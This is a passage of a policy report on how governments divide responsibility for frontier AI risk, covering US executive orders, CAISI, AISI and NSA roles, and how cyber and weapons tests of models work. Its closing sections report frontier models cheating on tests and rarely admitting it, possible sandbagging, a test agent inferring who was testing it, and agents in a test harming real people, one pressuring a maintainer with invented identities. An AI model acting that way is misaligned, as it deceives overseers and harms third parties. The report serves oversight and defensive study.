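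The prime minister could fix this without a new agency by naming one minister to answer for risks from general-purpose AI, and asking the institute and the intelligence agencies to report jointly to that minister. Home Affairs is probably better placed to handle emergencies, since most of what Australia can do in the first days is protect its own infrastructure. There is less reason to move the institute there, because it needs to recruit researchers and exchange results with foreign counterparts, most of which are in civilian ministries.

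Australia can do a fair amount alone. It can download open-weight models and test them without anyone's permission, including with their safeguards removed. It can test a closed model after release as an ordinary customer, though the safeguards will hide some of what the model can do. Australia can also regulate data centres on its soil. As The Strategist explains, the critical infrastructure law covered AI facilities only if they served the government or other critical infrastructure, and Parliament could widen it. Parliament could also put duties on foreign developers that sell in Australia. A developer might leave a market of 27 million people rather than comply, so the duties would work better if they matched those of a larger market such as the EU.

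A small country mostly depends on its allies for earlier access to models. Australia joined the international network of AI institutes in November 2024, a year before it announced its own institute. Membership lets its testers compare methods with the British and Americans, but it gives them no right to see an unreleased model. If AISI found something alarming under a confidentiality agreement with a company, it might not be free to tell the Australian government. Australian officials should ask now whether it could, and get the answer in writing.

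Diplomacy is the least certain option. The United States and China are unlikely to slow their race at Australia's request. Smaller practical efforts have a better record. In 1985, after Iraq used chemical weapons against Iran, Australia brought together 15 countries to coordinate their export controls on the ingredients. The resulting Australia Group now has more than 40 members and also covers biological materials. A similar group could agree on what to do when a dangerous model leaks, and countries could join without having frontier developers of their own.

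### Comparing the models

The ratings below are rough judgements based on these cases, and a particular country could do better or worse.

| Criterion | Science or industry ministry | Security secretariat | Intelligence chief | New agency | Coordinator in leader's office |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to secrets | Fair, with cleared staff | Good | Very good | Poor at first | Good |
| Technical staff | Good if pay is flexible | Fair, mostly borrowed | Fair, in other agencies | Poor at first | Poor |
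| Trust of companies and researchers | Good | Fair | Poor with researchers | Depends on its powers | Fair |
| Reach across ministries | Poor without the leader's help | Good | Fair | Fair | Good while the leader cares |
| Independence from promotion | Poor to fair | Fair | Depends on the remit | Good if the law requires it | Fair |
| Accountability | Good | Fair | Poor, as much is secret | Good | Fair |
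| Survival | Fair | Good | Poor without a law | Good | Good only with a law |

Some weaknesses are much easier to repair than others, so the columns should not simply be added up. A science ministry's institute can get cleared staff within a year or so, and a prime minister can extend its reach by chairing the committee that hears its results. An intelligence chief would find it much harder to win over researchers who want to publish, or to show the public how the agency reached a decision. This favours an institute in a civilian ministry, together with a coordinator who has a legal basis and can take urgent matters to the security council. France shows that a security secretariat can serve as the coordinator if the country already has a good one.

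The remaining weakness of this pairing is that science and industry ministries exist partly to help companies grow. Legislators could reduce this problem by letting the institute publish its findings without the minister's approval and by fixing its budget for several years. If ministers refused both measures, creating a separate agency might be worth the delay.

A government may have to start by putting a security body in charge if its civilian ministries are weak or corrupt, or if only its cyber agency has competent technical staff. It could still set a date for reviewing the arrangement.

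### Signs that a lead body is failing

The people who have stopped going to the official lead body are usually the first to notice that it lacks real authority. If AI companies start taking bad news to the White House or the NSA first, they have decided that somebody else is really in charge. Officials can check for this by comparing when a company first told anyone in government about an incident with when the lead body heard about it. A gap of a few hours is normal, but a gap of weeks means the body leads in name only.

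Staff departures are another early warning. Some turnover is healthy in an institute that competes with frontier companies for staff, but the lead body is in trouble if its senior technical posts stay empty for months or if nearly everyone who leaves joins a company it was testing. Legislators should ask for these figures every year, including how many posts people on loan fill.

A lead body that has lost its independence may look successful because it publishes guidance, signs agreements and holds meetings, but it never reaches a conclusion that the industry or its own ministry dislikes. One unwelcome finding in a year would be some reassurance. For the Super Intelligence Force, the obvious things to watch are the risk report from the president's advisers and whether the force meets its February deadline and publishes its decisions.

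A lead body with too little authority over ministries leaves their disputes unresolved. If the same disagreement between two ministries is on the agenda for a third meeting, nobody there has the power to settle it. A simple test is to ask the science, interior and defence ministries on the same morning who would take charge if a stolen frontier model appeared online that afternoon. If they give three different answers, the government has not yet chosen a lead body, even if it has announced one.

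## Dividing the work between ministries and agencies

A lead body is responsible for the government's overall handling of AI, but it can't do all the work because assessing a model's capability in warhead design takes different expertise from helping a rural hospital patch its computers. The United States is a useful case because its presidents have divided the work on paper three times in less than two years. Biden signed National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25) in October 2024. Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, and three days later he signed NSPM-11, which replaced NSM-25.

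### Eight jobs that need an owner

- Threat intelligence suits an intelligence agency, because foreign governments hide what they are building and whom they are spying on. The agency will learn little about accidents inside the country's own companies, so the AI institute should collect those.
- Model testing should go to different bodies for different dangers. A signals intelligence or cyber agency knows how real attackers work, so it suits cyber tests. Nuclear tests belong with the weapons laboratories, since hardly anyone else may see the correct answers. Much dangerous biology and chemistry is public, so an AI institute can lead there with help from health and defence scientists. It should also test for loss of control, which is mainly a machine learning problem.
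- Protection of developers suits the domestic security service, which can lawfully watch foreign spies and help to vet staff. The signals agency can help with the computers.
- Cyber defence suits the cyber agency, which already advises hospitals, banks and water companies.
- Export control suits the trade ministry. It has licensing officers and works with customs, though it needs intelligence about the buyers.
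- Crisis response suits an interior ministry or security secretariat, because it can reach many sectors within hours.
- Civilian harms, such as unfair lending or dismissal by software, suit the sector regulators and labour and consumer bodies that already enforce the law in those areas.
- Diplomacy suits the foreign ministry, with technical staff on loan from the AI institute to judge whether other countries could check a proposed limit.

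A small country can give several of these jobs to one body. For instance, the Australian Signals Directorate could reasonably handle both threat intelligence and cyber defence. Combining testing with export control would be a worse idea because a company will be less frank with testers who can also block its sales.

### How the United States has divided them

The Biden White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), or NSM-25, made the Commerce Department the main contact for AI developers. Commerce acted through its AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, which offered voluntary, unclassified tests. The NSA handled classified cyber tests. The Energy Department, which oversees the nuclear weapons laboratories, tested for nuclear and radiological dangers and had to report on them to the president every year, according to AIP.

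Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Summary of Biosecurity Provisions in the October 2024 National Security Memorandum* (2024) lists the biology tasks shared among several bodies. The institute had 180 days to try to test at least two frontier models, partly for their ability to speed up work on biological weapons. It also had to plan classified biological tests with Energy and Homeland Security. Energy would then start a pilot programme with laboratories able to run the tests, and Homeland Security would supply threat information and help interpret the results.

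Trump's executive order concerns cyber capability, and it moved much of the responsibility to other agencies. The Treasury, the NSA and the cyber agency CISA design the classified tests and the voluntary scheme for examining models before release. Their only obligation to NIST, the civilian standards agency that houses CAISI, is to consult it. The NSA's director then decides what counts as a covered frontier model after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and others from the Department of War, but the order doesn't list NIST among those to be consulted on that decision.

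The Treasury also leads a clearinghouse where AI companies and infrastructure operators coordinate how they find software flaws and distribute fixes. A cyber agency would be the more usual choice to lead it. The order doesn't explain the choice, but the Treasury has long-standing ties with banks, which are among the most likely targets of cyberattacks.

In NSPM-11, Trump assigned some work on risk as well as use. The Director of National Intelligence monitors foreign AI, and the State Department prepares a strategy for sharing the findings with allies. The secretaries of War and Energy, the intelligence director and the NSA's director must develop partnerships with companies to protect the companies' technology.

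| Job | NSM-25 (October 2024) | Executive Order 14409 (June 2026) | NSPM-11 (June 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main contact for developers | Commerce, through the AI Safety Institute | None named | None named |
| Cyber tests | NSA for classified tests, the institute for unclassified ones | Treasury, NSA and CISA design them; NSA director decides which models are covered; NIST consulted | Methods for the government's own systems only |
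| Nuclear tests | Energy | None named | None named |
| Biological tests | The institute, Energy and Homeland Security | None named | None named |
| Intelligence on foreign threats | Spying on US AI companies a top-tier priority | None named | Director of National Intelligence |
| Protection of developers | Agencies pass threat information to companies | An aim of the order, with no owner | War, Energy, the intelligence director and the NSA |
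| Finding and fixing software flaws | No clearinghouse | Treasury, with the National Cyber Director, NSA and CISA | Not covered |

The focus on hacking is understandable, because Claude Mythos Preview had just shown how good models were becoming at it and the NSA has more relevant expertise than NIST. But when Trump rescinded NSM-25, he removed the written instructions on nuclear and biological testing, and neither of his documents replaced them. He did not address NSPM-11 to the Commerce or health departments, both of which had received NSM-25.

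Some omissions look accidental. In NSPM-11 the White House defines "AI incident response" as preparing for, detecting and recovering from failures of AI systems, then never uses the phrase again. Perhaps someone cut the clause that used it, or that clause is in the classified annex. The FBI, which leads on catching foreign spies inside the United States, received the memorandum but is not among the four bodies that must develop partnerships to protect AI companies. It can still help, and in September it joined the NSA and CISA in warning about Chinese distillation. An engineer who suspects a colleague of passing secrets to a foreign government would still do better to call the FBI than the Energy Department.

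Export control also fits poorly into this division of work. In May 2025, the Commerce Department's export bureau dropped the rule that would have created a category for model weights, as the Harvard Law Review notes. Yet in June 2026 Commerce used export controls, the government's strongest tool, to make Anthropic withdraw its newest models. A different part of the department is only consulted about how to test frontier models.

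Neither of Trump's documents deals with civilian harms such as unfair lending, beyond an instruction to the attorney general to prosecute people who use AI for hacking. That omission is defensible, since regulators already have their own laws. Diplomacy is a bigger gap, because the State Department's strategy is about the threat from foreign AI and neither document makes anyone responsible for negotiating shared limits or warning another country about an American AI accident.

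### What the agencies had delivered

The clearinghouse was due on 2 July. The White House announced it on 14 July under the name GOLD EAGLE, according to K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026). The White House (2026) said that the clearinghouse was already receiving reports of flaws and prioritising them, but gave no figures for how many had been fixed. Developers of open-source models are taking part, but the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, did not name them (Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026)).

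Officials had until 1 August to design the tests and the voluntary scheme for pre-release access, and the White House said it finished the scheme on time. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The tests and thresholds are classified. The White House has also kept the document describing the scheme private, although The Next Web pointed out that it is unclassified.

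At a meeting in early August, officials showed companies the document but did not let them scan or photograph it, so the companies have essentially had to rely on memory, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 9 September. Companies still did not know how to approach the government, who would review their models or exactly which models the scheme covered.

Officials had not finished dividing the work by mid-August, though they may have met their deadline for a document. The White House was still deciding what NIST and CISA would do in the evaluations, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026). That month the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said the agency was talking to frontier companies but did not say whether any had given it an unreleased model (Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official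 says* (2026)).

Several of the order's other tasks are worded in ways that make them hard for outsiders to check. The Secretary of War, for example, had 30 days to "prioritize the cyber defense" of the department's systems, which almost any activity would satisfy. CISA had the same 30 days to issue binding directives for civilian agencies, which is much easier to verify because a directive is a dated document.

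NSPM-11 set a deadline of 3 October for the partnerships to protect AI companies. On 8 December, *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the NSA was working with developers to counter foreign spying. According to reports earlier that week, the agency had also asked AI companies to pause or narrow their research on cryptography. The NSA did not say whether it had. If the reports are right, companies are getting security help from an agency that also wants to influence what they study, and they might reasonably wonder whether refusing its requests would affect that help.

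### Following one model through the order

Suppose an American developer has nearly finished a closed model. In the company's own tests, the model breaks into a simulated corporate network without help. It also answers some questions about growing a dangerous virus better than the staff expected, though they can't tell whether a novice could succeed with its advice. The company decides to report both findings.

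The company begins by asking the government whether the model is covered. The White House order allows for this question but does not name an office to receive it. The company could try the NSA, whose director makes the decision, or CAISI, which already has testing agreements with several developers. The NSA has no deadline for answering, so a company with a launch date can't count on a quick reply, even though one would be in everyone's interest.

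The NSA then assesses the model's hacking ability with the classified tests, and its director concludes that the model is covered. The company may never see the full assessment, because officials share it only "as appropriate". The company can decline to take part in the program but can't refuse the designation, as Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, pointed out in a post quoted by Breaking Defense (2026).

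A company that takes part gives the government access to its model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 4 August that the conditions include a high-security environment, limits on which employees can use the model and detailed logs of who does. Officials also encouraged companies to hand over versions close to the finished product. The test results will then apply to the model that customers get, but the company will have less time to fix serious problems. If testers find a problem on day 25 and retraining takes six weeks, the company will have to delay the launch or release the model with the problem.

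During this period, the company and the government choose trusted partners to get the model early. These might include a bank, a power company and a hospital group, which would use it to find flaws in their own software. The clearinghouse could coordinate the repairs so that companies don't duplicate work on the same bug. The company then releases the model more widely.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 went through a similar process before the scheme was finished. OpenAI showed the model to the government and, at the government's request, launched it on 26 June with only a small group of partners. The administration cleared a broad release by 8 July. This account comes from the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, which strongly criticises the administration and argues that OpenAI agreed partly because it had seen what happened to Anthropic. Whatever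 OpenAI's motive, the company and the government handled the release of a powerful model in less than two weeks.

### The biological finding

The order does not clearly provide for the company's second finding, which concerns virology. Its tests measure only cyber capability. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA lead the scheme, and none of them is an obvious judge of virology. They may coordinate with other agencies "as appropriate", so an NSA official could consult the Energy Department or the National Institutes of Health (NIH), but the order does not require this or assign anyone to act on the answer.

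In this example, the government at least notices the model because it is good at hacking. A model with expert knowledge of viruses but mediocre hacking skills would fall below the threshold, and its developer would have no reason to enter the scheme. Specialised models trained to design proteins or genomes could easily be like this.

The unpublished document might widen the scope. Axios reported in August that the document defines a covered model as a closed model with state-of-the-art capabilities and "national security risks", but doesn't define those risks. Officials could read the phrase to include biology or to mean only hacking, as in the order, so the company would have to ask which reading applies.

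NSM-25 set out a process for classified testing of AI models, though agencies may never have finished putting it in place. The plan for classified tests of biological risks was due in May 2025 and the Energy Department's pilot programme that July, both after Biden had left office.

The best remaining route is through CAISI, now officially CAISSI. NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* still describes it as industry's "primary point of contact" for testing, and its unclassified evaluations cover biosecurity and chemical weapons as well as hacking. It has stayed active in these areas. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that Scale AI published DualChem, a test of chemistry risks made in partnership with CAISSI, in October. NIST is also taking comments until 22 February 2027 on draft guidance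 for measuring "uplift", or how much a model helps people do something they otherwise could not.

The institute can get help from the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which it formed in November 2024 and chairs. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the first members as the Defense Department, including the NSA; the Energy Department and ten of its laboratories; Homeland Security, including CISA; and NIH. By May 2026 people from more than ten agencies were taking part. They jointly develop tests and assess risks, and they attack models to look for weaknesses. Their subjects include nuclear, chemical and biological dangers, cyber security, critical infrastructure and conventional weapons.

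If the developer has an agreement with CAISI, its biological finding could therefore reach people qualified to assess it. CAISI might test a version of the model with the safeguards reduced or removed, as it often does, and bring in virologists from NIH and weapons specialists from a Department of Energy laboratory. The agreements it signed in May with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI also allow classified testing, and it had completed more than 40 evaluations by then (Digital Watch's *CAISI expands frontier AI testing with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI*).

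This route depends on goodwill, because a company can decline to sign an agreement and a commerce secretary could rewrite the institute's duties. NIST described TRAINS as a way of carrying out NSM-25, which Trump has since rescinded, so the task force needs a new written basis. If the scientists conclude after testing that the model would substantially help a novice to grow the virus, CAISI can tell the company and other agencies, but none of the three documents names an official who would then decide whether to ask for a delay.

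Other rules fill only parts of the gap. The government's July policy on risky virus research mostly doesn't cover computational work. California's frontier AI law makes large developers publish how they assess catastrophic risks, including help with biological weapons, but a state emergency office has no weapons laboratory to test such a finding. If the company sells in Europe, the EU's AI Act requires it to assess and reduce such risks, so EU officials may have a clearer right to ask about the finding than any US federal agency.

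The simplest fix would be to add two sentences to the order, one requiring the NSA to pass any biological or chemical finding to CAISI within a day and another naming the official who decides what happens next. Nuclear findings need the same provisions. The Energy Department still has the right experts, but the requirement for an annual report to the president ended along with NSM-25.

### Where such divisions break down

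The trouble between the NSA and CAISI began before the order. In May 2026, Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026) cited a Washington Post report that spy agencies and the Commerce Department disagreed over who should test models. Reports emerged in June that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its findings. Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, then wrote to two White House officials, praising the expertise of both bodies and asking the administration to let them work together and to allow publication where possible (Senator Budd's office, 2026). CAISI later published an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, so any ban was not complete.

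When two bodies think they are responsible for the same job, their disagreement tends to reach newspapers and legislators before anyone settles it, and companies may get different verdicts on the same model. A government can avoid this by naming one decision-maker for each danger. It should still keep both testing teams, because two will probably find more problems than one, and the decision-maker should see both sets of results.

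A job that no agency owns is harder to spot because nobody complains about it. In the United States, biological findings and loss of control are both examples. CAISI says it concentrates on hacking, biology and chemical weapons. Its advice on preparing for incidents while companies train and test models helps, but neither of Trump's June documents makes anyone responsible for judging whether a commercial model could escape its developer's control. There is a similar gap for open-weight models. Their developers can join the clearinghouse, but the pre-release scheme doesn't cover their models, and CAISI assessed GLM-5.2 only after anyone could download it.

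Officials can look for these gaps by sending a few invented reports through the system, such as one about a biological finding or a model that copied itself to another computer, and recording how long each takes to reach someone with authority to act. They could also make whoever receives a report responsible for it by default until another body accepts it in writing. This would annoy some agencies, but it would stop reports from going unhandled because each recipient assumed they belonged to someone else.

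Funding is a more familiar weakness. The White House built GOLD EAGLE with "existing authorities and resources", so the staff presumably came from other work. The Congressional Research Service also found it unclear how agencies would pay to extend cyber tools and services to states and local authorities. In NSPM-11, Trump made the plan for a national security AI test range depend on Congress providing the money. An unfunded task may still get a public launch, and the warning signs appear later, when most of the staff are on loan or officials can say how many meetings they held but not how many flaws they fixed. Each task in an order should have a cost and a budget line, and a government that can't find the money should say publicly what it will drop.

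The agency responsible for a job can also lack the tools to do it. In April, the NSA and CAISI had access to Mythos Preview but CISA did not, according to Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026). CISA has to help hospitals and water companies defend themselves against models of that kind. A lead body could catch such gaps by keeping a list of which agencies need each new model and which of them have it.

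Companies are the first to notice when agencies duplicate each other's work. A frontier developer could now hear from the NSA about whether its model is covered, from CAISI about its testing agreement, from the Treasury about software flaws, from the Energy Department about theft and from the Super Intelligence Force about incidents. Even a single agency's request can cover several different things. When Kosiba said that the NSA wanted "access to all the models", Defense One noted that this could mean using a model through the company's own service, running a copy inside government or getting access to one for security tests of classified networks. Every extra copy also gives foreign spies another target. In NSPM-11, Trump told agencies to coordinate their approaches to industry "when practicable", wording that makes the instruction easy for busy agencies to ignore.

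The usual remedy is a single contact point. The United States already has one in name, CAISI, but no rule makes other agencies use it. It would be better for CAISI to receive each report once, record it and pass it within a day to every agency that needs it. Agencies would send their questions back through CAISI, and companies could report each year how often they had to supply the same document twice. CAISI would need enough staff to avoid becoming a bottleneck, including some with clearance to handle secret material. Companies should still be able to call the NSA or FBI directly during an attack.

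The contact point does not need to make the decisions. A joint task force like TRAINS can supply the expertise, but its members answer to their own departments and its chair can't order them to act, so those orders have to come from the named decision-makers. If the developer in the example sent one report on a Monday, it should know by Friday which official has the hacking result and which has the biological one.

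## Testing models for national security risks

Officials can act sensibly on a test result only if they know how the testers got it. A model that "took over a network in 3 of 10 attempts" may have had an hour or a week to try, and may have run with its safeguards on or off.

### How a test works

Testers begin with a threat, and a narrow one works best. "AI-assisted hacking" is too broad to test, but "a criminal with no specialist skills takes over a small company's network" identifies an attacker, a target and an outcome, so testers can work out what a model would have to do.

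They then define the capability that would matter. To take over a network, a model has to complete a long chain of steps without losing track. Short puzzles can't measure this, but they do show which separate skills a model has, so AISI uses both short puzzles and longer tests. In its capture-the-flag exercises, a model breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text. In its cyber ranges, which are simulated networks, a model has to attack many machines in sequence. The 32-step attack that Claude Mythos Preview completed was on one of these ranges, The Last Ones, which has about 20 machines.

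Test results also depend on the testers' access to the model. Testers who use a model as ordinary customers may learn more about its safeguards than about what the model can do, so government testers often get a version with the safeguards off. Results from that version show what someone who stole the model could do with it, but they overstate what an ordinary user could get from it.

The tasks need a fixed limit on effort, which AISI measures in tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. AISI allowed Claude Mythos Preview up to 100 million tokens per attempt on The Last Ones. The model was still improving at that limit, so an attacker who could pay for more tokens would probably have done better. AISI has since found that raising such limits also changes how fast frontier models appear to improve.

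Testers also need something to compare the score with, such as earlier models' scores or the time human experts take. AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, would succeed 80% of the time at cyber tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, given 2.5 million tokens per task. For weapons, the important comparison is with people who don't have the model. Testers can give one group of novices the internet, and another group the internet and the model. If 10% of the first group and 12% of the second complete a laboratory task, then even if the model's answers look expert, it has added little.

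Testers should set the threshold before anyone sees the results, and should allow for repeated attempts. If a model succeeds once in ten attempts and the attempts are independent, an attacker who tries 22 times has about a 90% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9^22 ≈ 0.90). Failed attempts might alert a real company and make later ones harder, but the attacker could instead try 22 different companies.

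A useful report gives the model's version, the budget, the state of the safeguards and the number of attempts. Ten attempts are few enough that, after 3 successes, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. Counting the steps completed in each attempt helps, because it uses information from the failures too. Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

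Most of this work does not need state secrets:

| Step | Does it need secret information? |
|---|---|
| Choose a threat | Sometimes, to know what real attackers are trying to do |
| Define the capability | Yes for nuclear weapons, seldom for hacking |
| Obtain access | No, though companies will want confidentiality |
| Build the tasks | Yes for nuclear weapons; testers may keep other tasks private so that developers can't train models on them |
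| Compare | Rarely |
| Set a threshold | Not necessarily, though officials may fear that developers will aim just below a published one |
| Report | Only for details that would help an attacker |

### Recent results and what they changed

Zero Energy, AISI's hardest cyber range so far, has stronger security controls than The Last Ones, and AISI did not plant a way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 1 December 2026) reports that these two OpenAI models solved the range in every run they completed, with their cyber safeguards off. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never solved it. The result removes some of the doubt AISI had in April about well-defended networks, though a simulation can't reproduce everything a real security team would do.

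The published result most clearly affected advice to defenders. The National Cyber Security Centre, which AISI had consulted on its harder ranges, warned that progress in frontier models had changed the risks for all organisations. OpenAI had already released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so the published result came too late to affect the launch, whatever AISI had told the company privately.

AISI also pools its results to estimate trends. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, covered two years of testing and found that performance in some areas was doubling every eight months. In February 2026, AISI cut its estimate of the doubling time for cyber tasks to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded that trend, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. If models could handle 16-minute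 tasks at the start of a year, by the end of it they would handle 45-minute tasks at the slower rate and 94-minute tasks at the faster one.

It is hard to trace any single decision to the trends report, and AISI cautions that its curve is not a prediction. The report is most useful for deciding how often to test, because officials who used the first estimate to plan yearly checks would have expected roughly a threefold change between checks, when the actual change was sixfold or more.

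CAISI has published several evaluations of Chinese models. One, in 2025, compared DeepSeek's models with American ones on performance, cost, security and adoption. A later one found that Kimi K2 Thinking was highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, and that in its first month it had only a tenth as many downloads as DeepSeek R1 (CAISI). Adoption figures help officials judge how many people a flaw would affect, but they also measure commercial success, which is separate from how dangerous a model is.

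In April 2026 CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and put it about eight months behind the frontier, averaged over many subjects. AISI's estimate, which covered only hacking, put the same model and another Chinese one, GLM-5.2, four to seven months behind. Officials planning for cyberattacks should use AISI's figure, because a model can be closer to the frontier in hacking than it is on average.

The two institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University that covers 41 flaws in the engine that runs web page code in Chrome. CAISI (2026) reported that Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, until then the strongest open-weight model at hacking. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice, while the best models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks. It completed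 The Last Ones once in ten attempts, and its safeguards never stopped it from attempting an attack during the tests.

CAISI and AISI published these results on 23 July, a week after Moonshot put the model online and four days before its deadline for releasing the weights. There is no sign that the test changed Moonshot's plans, and neither government had much influence over the company. But defenders did get a few days' notice before the weights were due, and some evidence that the model was well short of the frontier.

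The US National Nuclear Security Administration's (NNSA) work with Anthropic led more directly to a screening tool. For a year, NNSA staff attacked Claude models in a secure environment to see what information they could extract. They then gave Anthropic a list of signs that distinguish worrying questions about weapons from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. Anthropic said NNSA wrote the list at a classification level that allowed it to share the list with the company. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a program that sorts conversations much as a spam filter sorts email.

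In tests, the classifier caught 94.8% of the nuclear weapons queries and raised no false alarms, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025). Anthropic then used it on real conversations and planned to share the method with other developers through their industry body.

Those figures come from artificial prompts, so they may not hold for real users. If the testers had tried 300 harmless questions, for example, and seen no false alarms, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 1%, or 10,000 wrongly flagged conversations in every million. The missed 5.2% would matter less if a bomb-maker had to ask many questions, unless some particular wording always got through. But the method is a good model for other secret subjects, because NNSA kept the weapons knowledge and gave the company only what it needed.

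### Before or after release, and who can insist

If a government tests a model before release, the developer has time to fix what the testers find, but may keep changing the model after the test. Testing after release covers the model people actually use, but it comes too late to stop an open-weight model from spreading. It makes sense to test both before and after release, and to run the first test early for any model whose weights the developer plans to publish.

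Without a company's cooperation, outsiders can test far less before release. The non-profit evaluator METR lists 15 evaluation reports in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. It worked with the developers on 12 of them. The other three covered DeepSeek and Qwen models, whose Chinese developers publish the weights.

The voluntary US scheme has one advantage over compulsion. A willing company can lend engineers to explain the model's quirks, and testers would not get that help from a company that handed over its model only because the law required it. But the developer with the most to hide can decline to take part. Secrecy may also deter honest companies because, as the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) points out, developers may not know in advance whether a model meets the classified threshold.

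### Secret or published tests

Officials have practical reasons to keep test tasks and thresholds private, besides protecting dangerous answers such as those about nuclear weapons. A developer could train a model on published tasks, perhaps by accident, and raise its score without changing its real ability. If officials publish the exact threshold, a company that wants to avoid scrutiny can stop just short of it.

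Publication lets outsiders catch the testers' mistakes. It also helps people who will never have a security clearance, such as the head of IT at a water company.

AISI describes its ranges, budgets and results in some detail. For classified tests, a government could at least publish how many models it assessed, how many crossed the threshold and how often it could not decide. Comparing classified results with CAISI's published ones would be another partial check, because assessments under Executive Order 14409 may build on CAISI's existing evaluations, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). If the two ranked the same models very differently, the government should have to explain why.

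### State staff or outside evaluators

Mingyan Liu argues in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (October 2026) that the NSA has too much authority, because it helps write the classified tests and also decides which models meet the standard, with no outside expert to catch its errors.

Liu proposes that federally funded research and development centres do the testing. These centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, do classified technical work for the government and can't take money from the AI companies they would assess. A developer would give its model to a centre, which would run the classified tests on isolated computers and keep full logs. For each standard, the centre would report that the model exceeded the threshold, that it did not, or that the result was undetermined. The NSA's director would still make the final decision, but another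 organisation's written findings would be on record.

Letting testers answer "undetermined" is a good idea. A model that fails all ten of its attempts could still have a true success rate of about 25%, and testers who have to choose between yes and no will be tempted to answer no.

Liu suggests budgeting $30–75 million for the first year and $20–50 million a year after that, with about 15 to 30 evaluations a year at the start. That comes to roughly $0.7–3.3 million per evaluation in later years. The work would need 38 to 58 staff-years, less than 1% of the staff-years Congress lets the Pentagon buy from such centres. These are rough figures, and Liu says the department would have to make a formal estimate.

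Liu argues against giving the money to CAISI because it has too few staff to finish enough evaluations within 30 days and is not a national security body. But the same money could pay for more CAISI staff. The second reason is better, although CAISI already works with cleared staff from other agencies.

The centres would also be only partly independent. The Department of War sponsors them, and the NSA belongs to that department. A centre would find it harder to displease its sponsor than to displease OpenAI. Liu accepts that the centres are not perfectly insulated but argues that they would still be a significant improvement. That seems right, as long as nobody presents them as a substitute for published evidence.

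Liu also proposes that NIST publish criteria for choosing the "trusted partners" who get powerful models early. These would include a real role in protecting critical infrastructure, enough security to guard the model and a willingness to log its use. Otherwise, officials might favour firms they already know. In 2021 CISA set up a partnership with industry without clear membership rules, and its first members were mostly large cloud and security companies. CISA's advisers later told it to clarify how others could join.

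### Where tests fall short

A test before public release may come long after a company has started using the model internally. During that time, staff can use it to write code, run experiments and help train its successor, and a thief could steal it. The US scheme counts its 30 days back from release to outside partners, so it doesn't require a test at the start of internal use. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot assessment of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The pilot shows that such a check is possible when companies agree to it. A government could ask for one on the day a model becomes available to most employees.

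Short test periods lead testers to underestimate what models can do. Real attackers can spend months learning how to get the best results from a model and use as much computing time as they can pay for, while testers may have only a month. Testers can partly make up for this by preparing their tasks beforehand and by reporting whether the model's results were still improving when the testing budget ran out.

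Anyone can modify an open-weight model after it has been tested. In October, AISI assessed a safeguard for biological models, the removal of dangerous material from their training data. It worked well but might not survive fine-tuning (further training on new examples). Tests of open-weight models should therefore include a serious attempt to undo their safeguards, because other people will try to do so soon after release.

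Test results also go out of date quickly. In April only Mythos Preview had completed The Last Ones. By July four closed models had done so, the best in 7 of 10 attempts, and an open-weight model had done it once. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported on 8 December that Moonshot's newer model, whose weights came out in November, performed about as well on three harder ranges as a leading closed model from June. An official who relied on the July report on Kimi K3 would by then have badly underestimated the capabilities of models that anyone could download.

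Models can distort their own test results. All five frontier models that AISI tested for cheating took banned shortcuts. When asked afterwards, they called this wrong less than half the time, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. Cheating can make a model look more skilled than it is, so testers have to read the record of what it did as well as the score. A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. It would first have to realise that it was being tested, which is plausible because an AI agent that AISI ran in a closed-off environment worked out the institute's name and the identity of one of its staff.

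Testing can cause harm too. On 28 July 2026, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems during a routine cyber test. The testers had given the agents internet access and switched off some safety filters, and AISI's *Incident Report* describes how some agents acted against real people and organisations. One of the models, Claude Mythos 5, invented identities to pressure a volunteer software maintainer into accepting malicious code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

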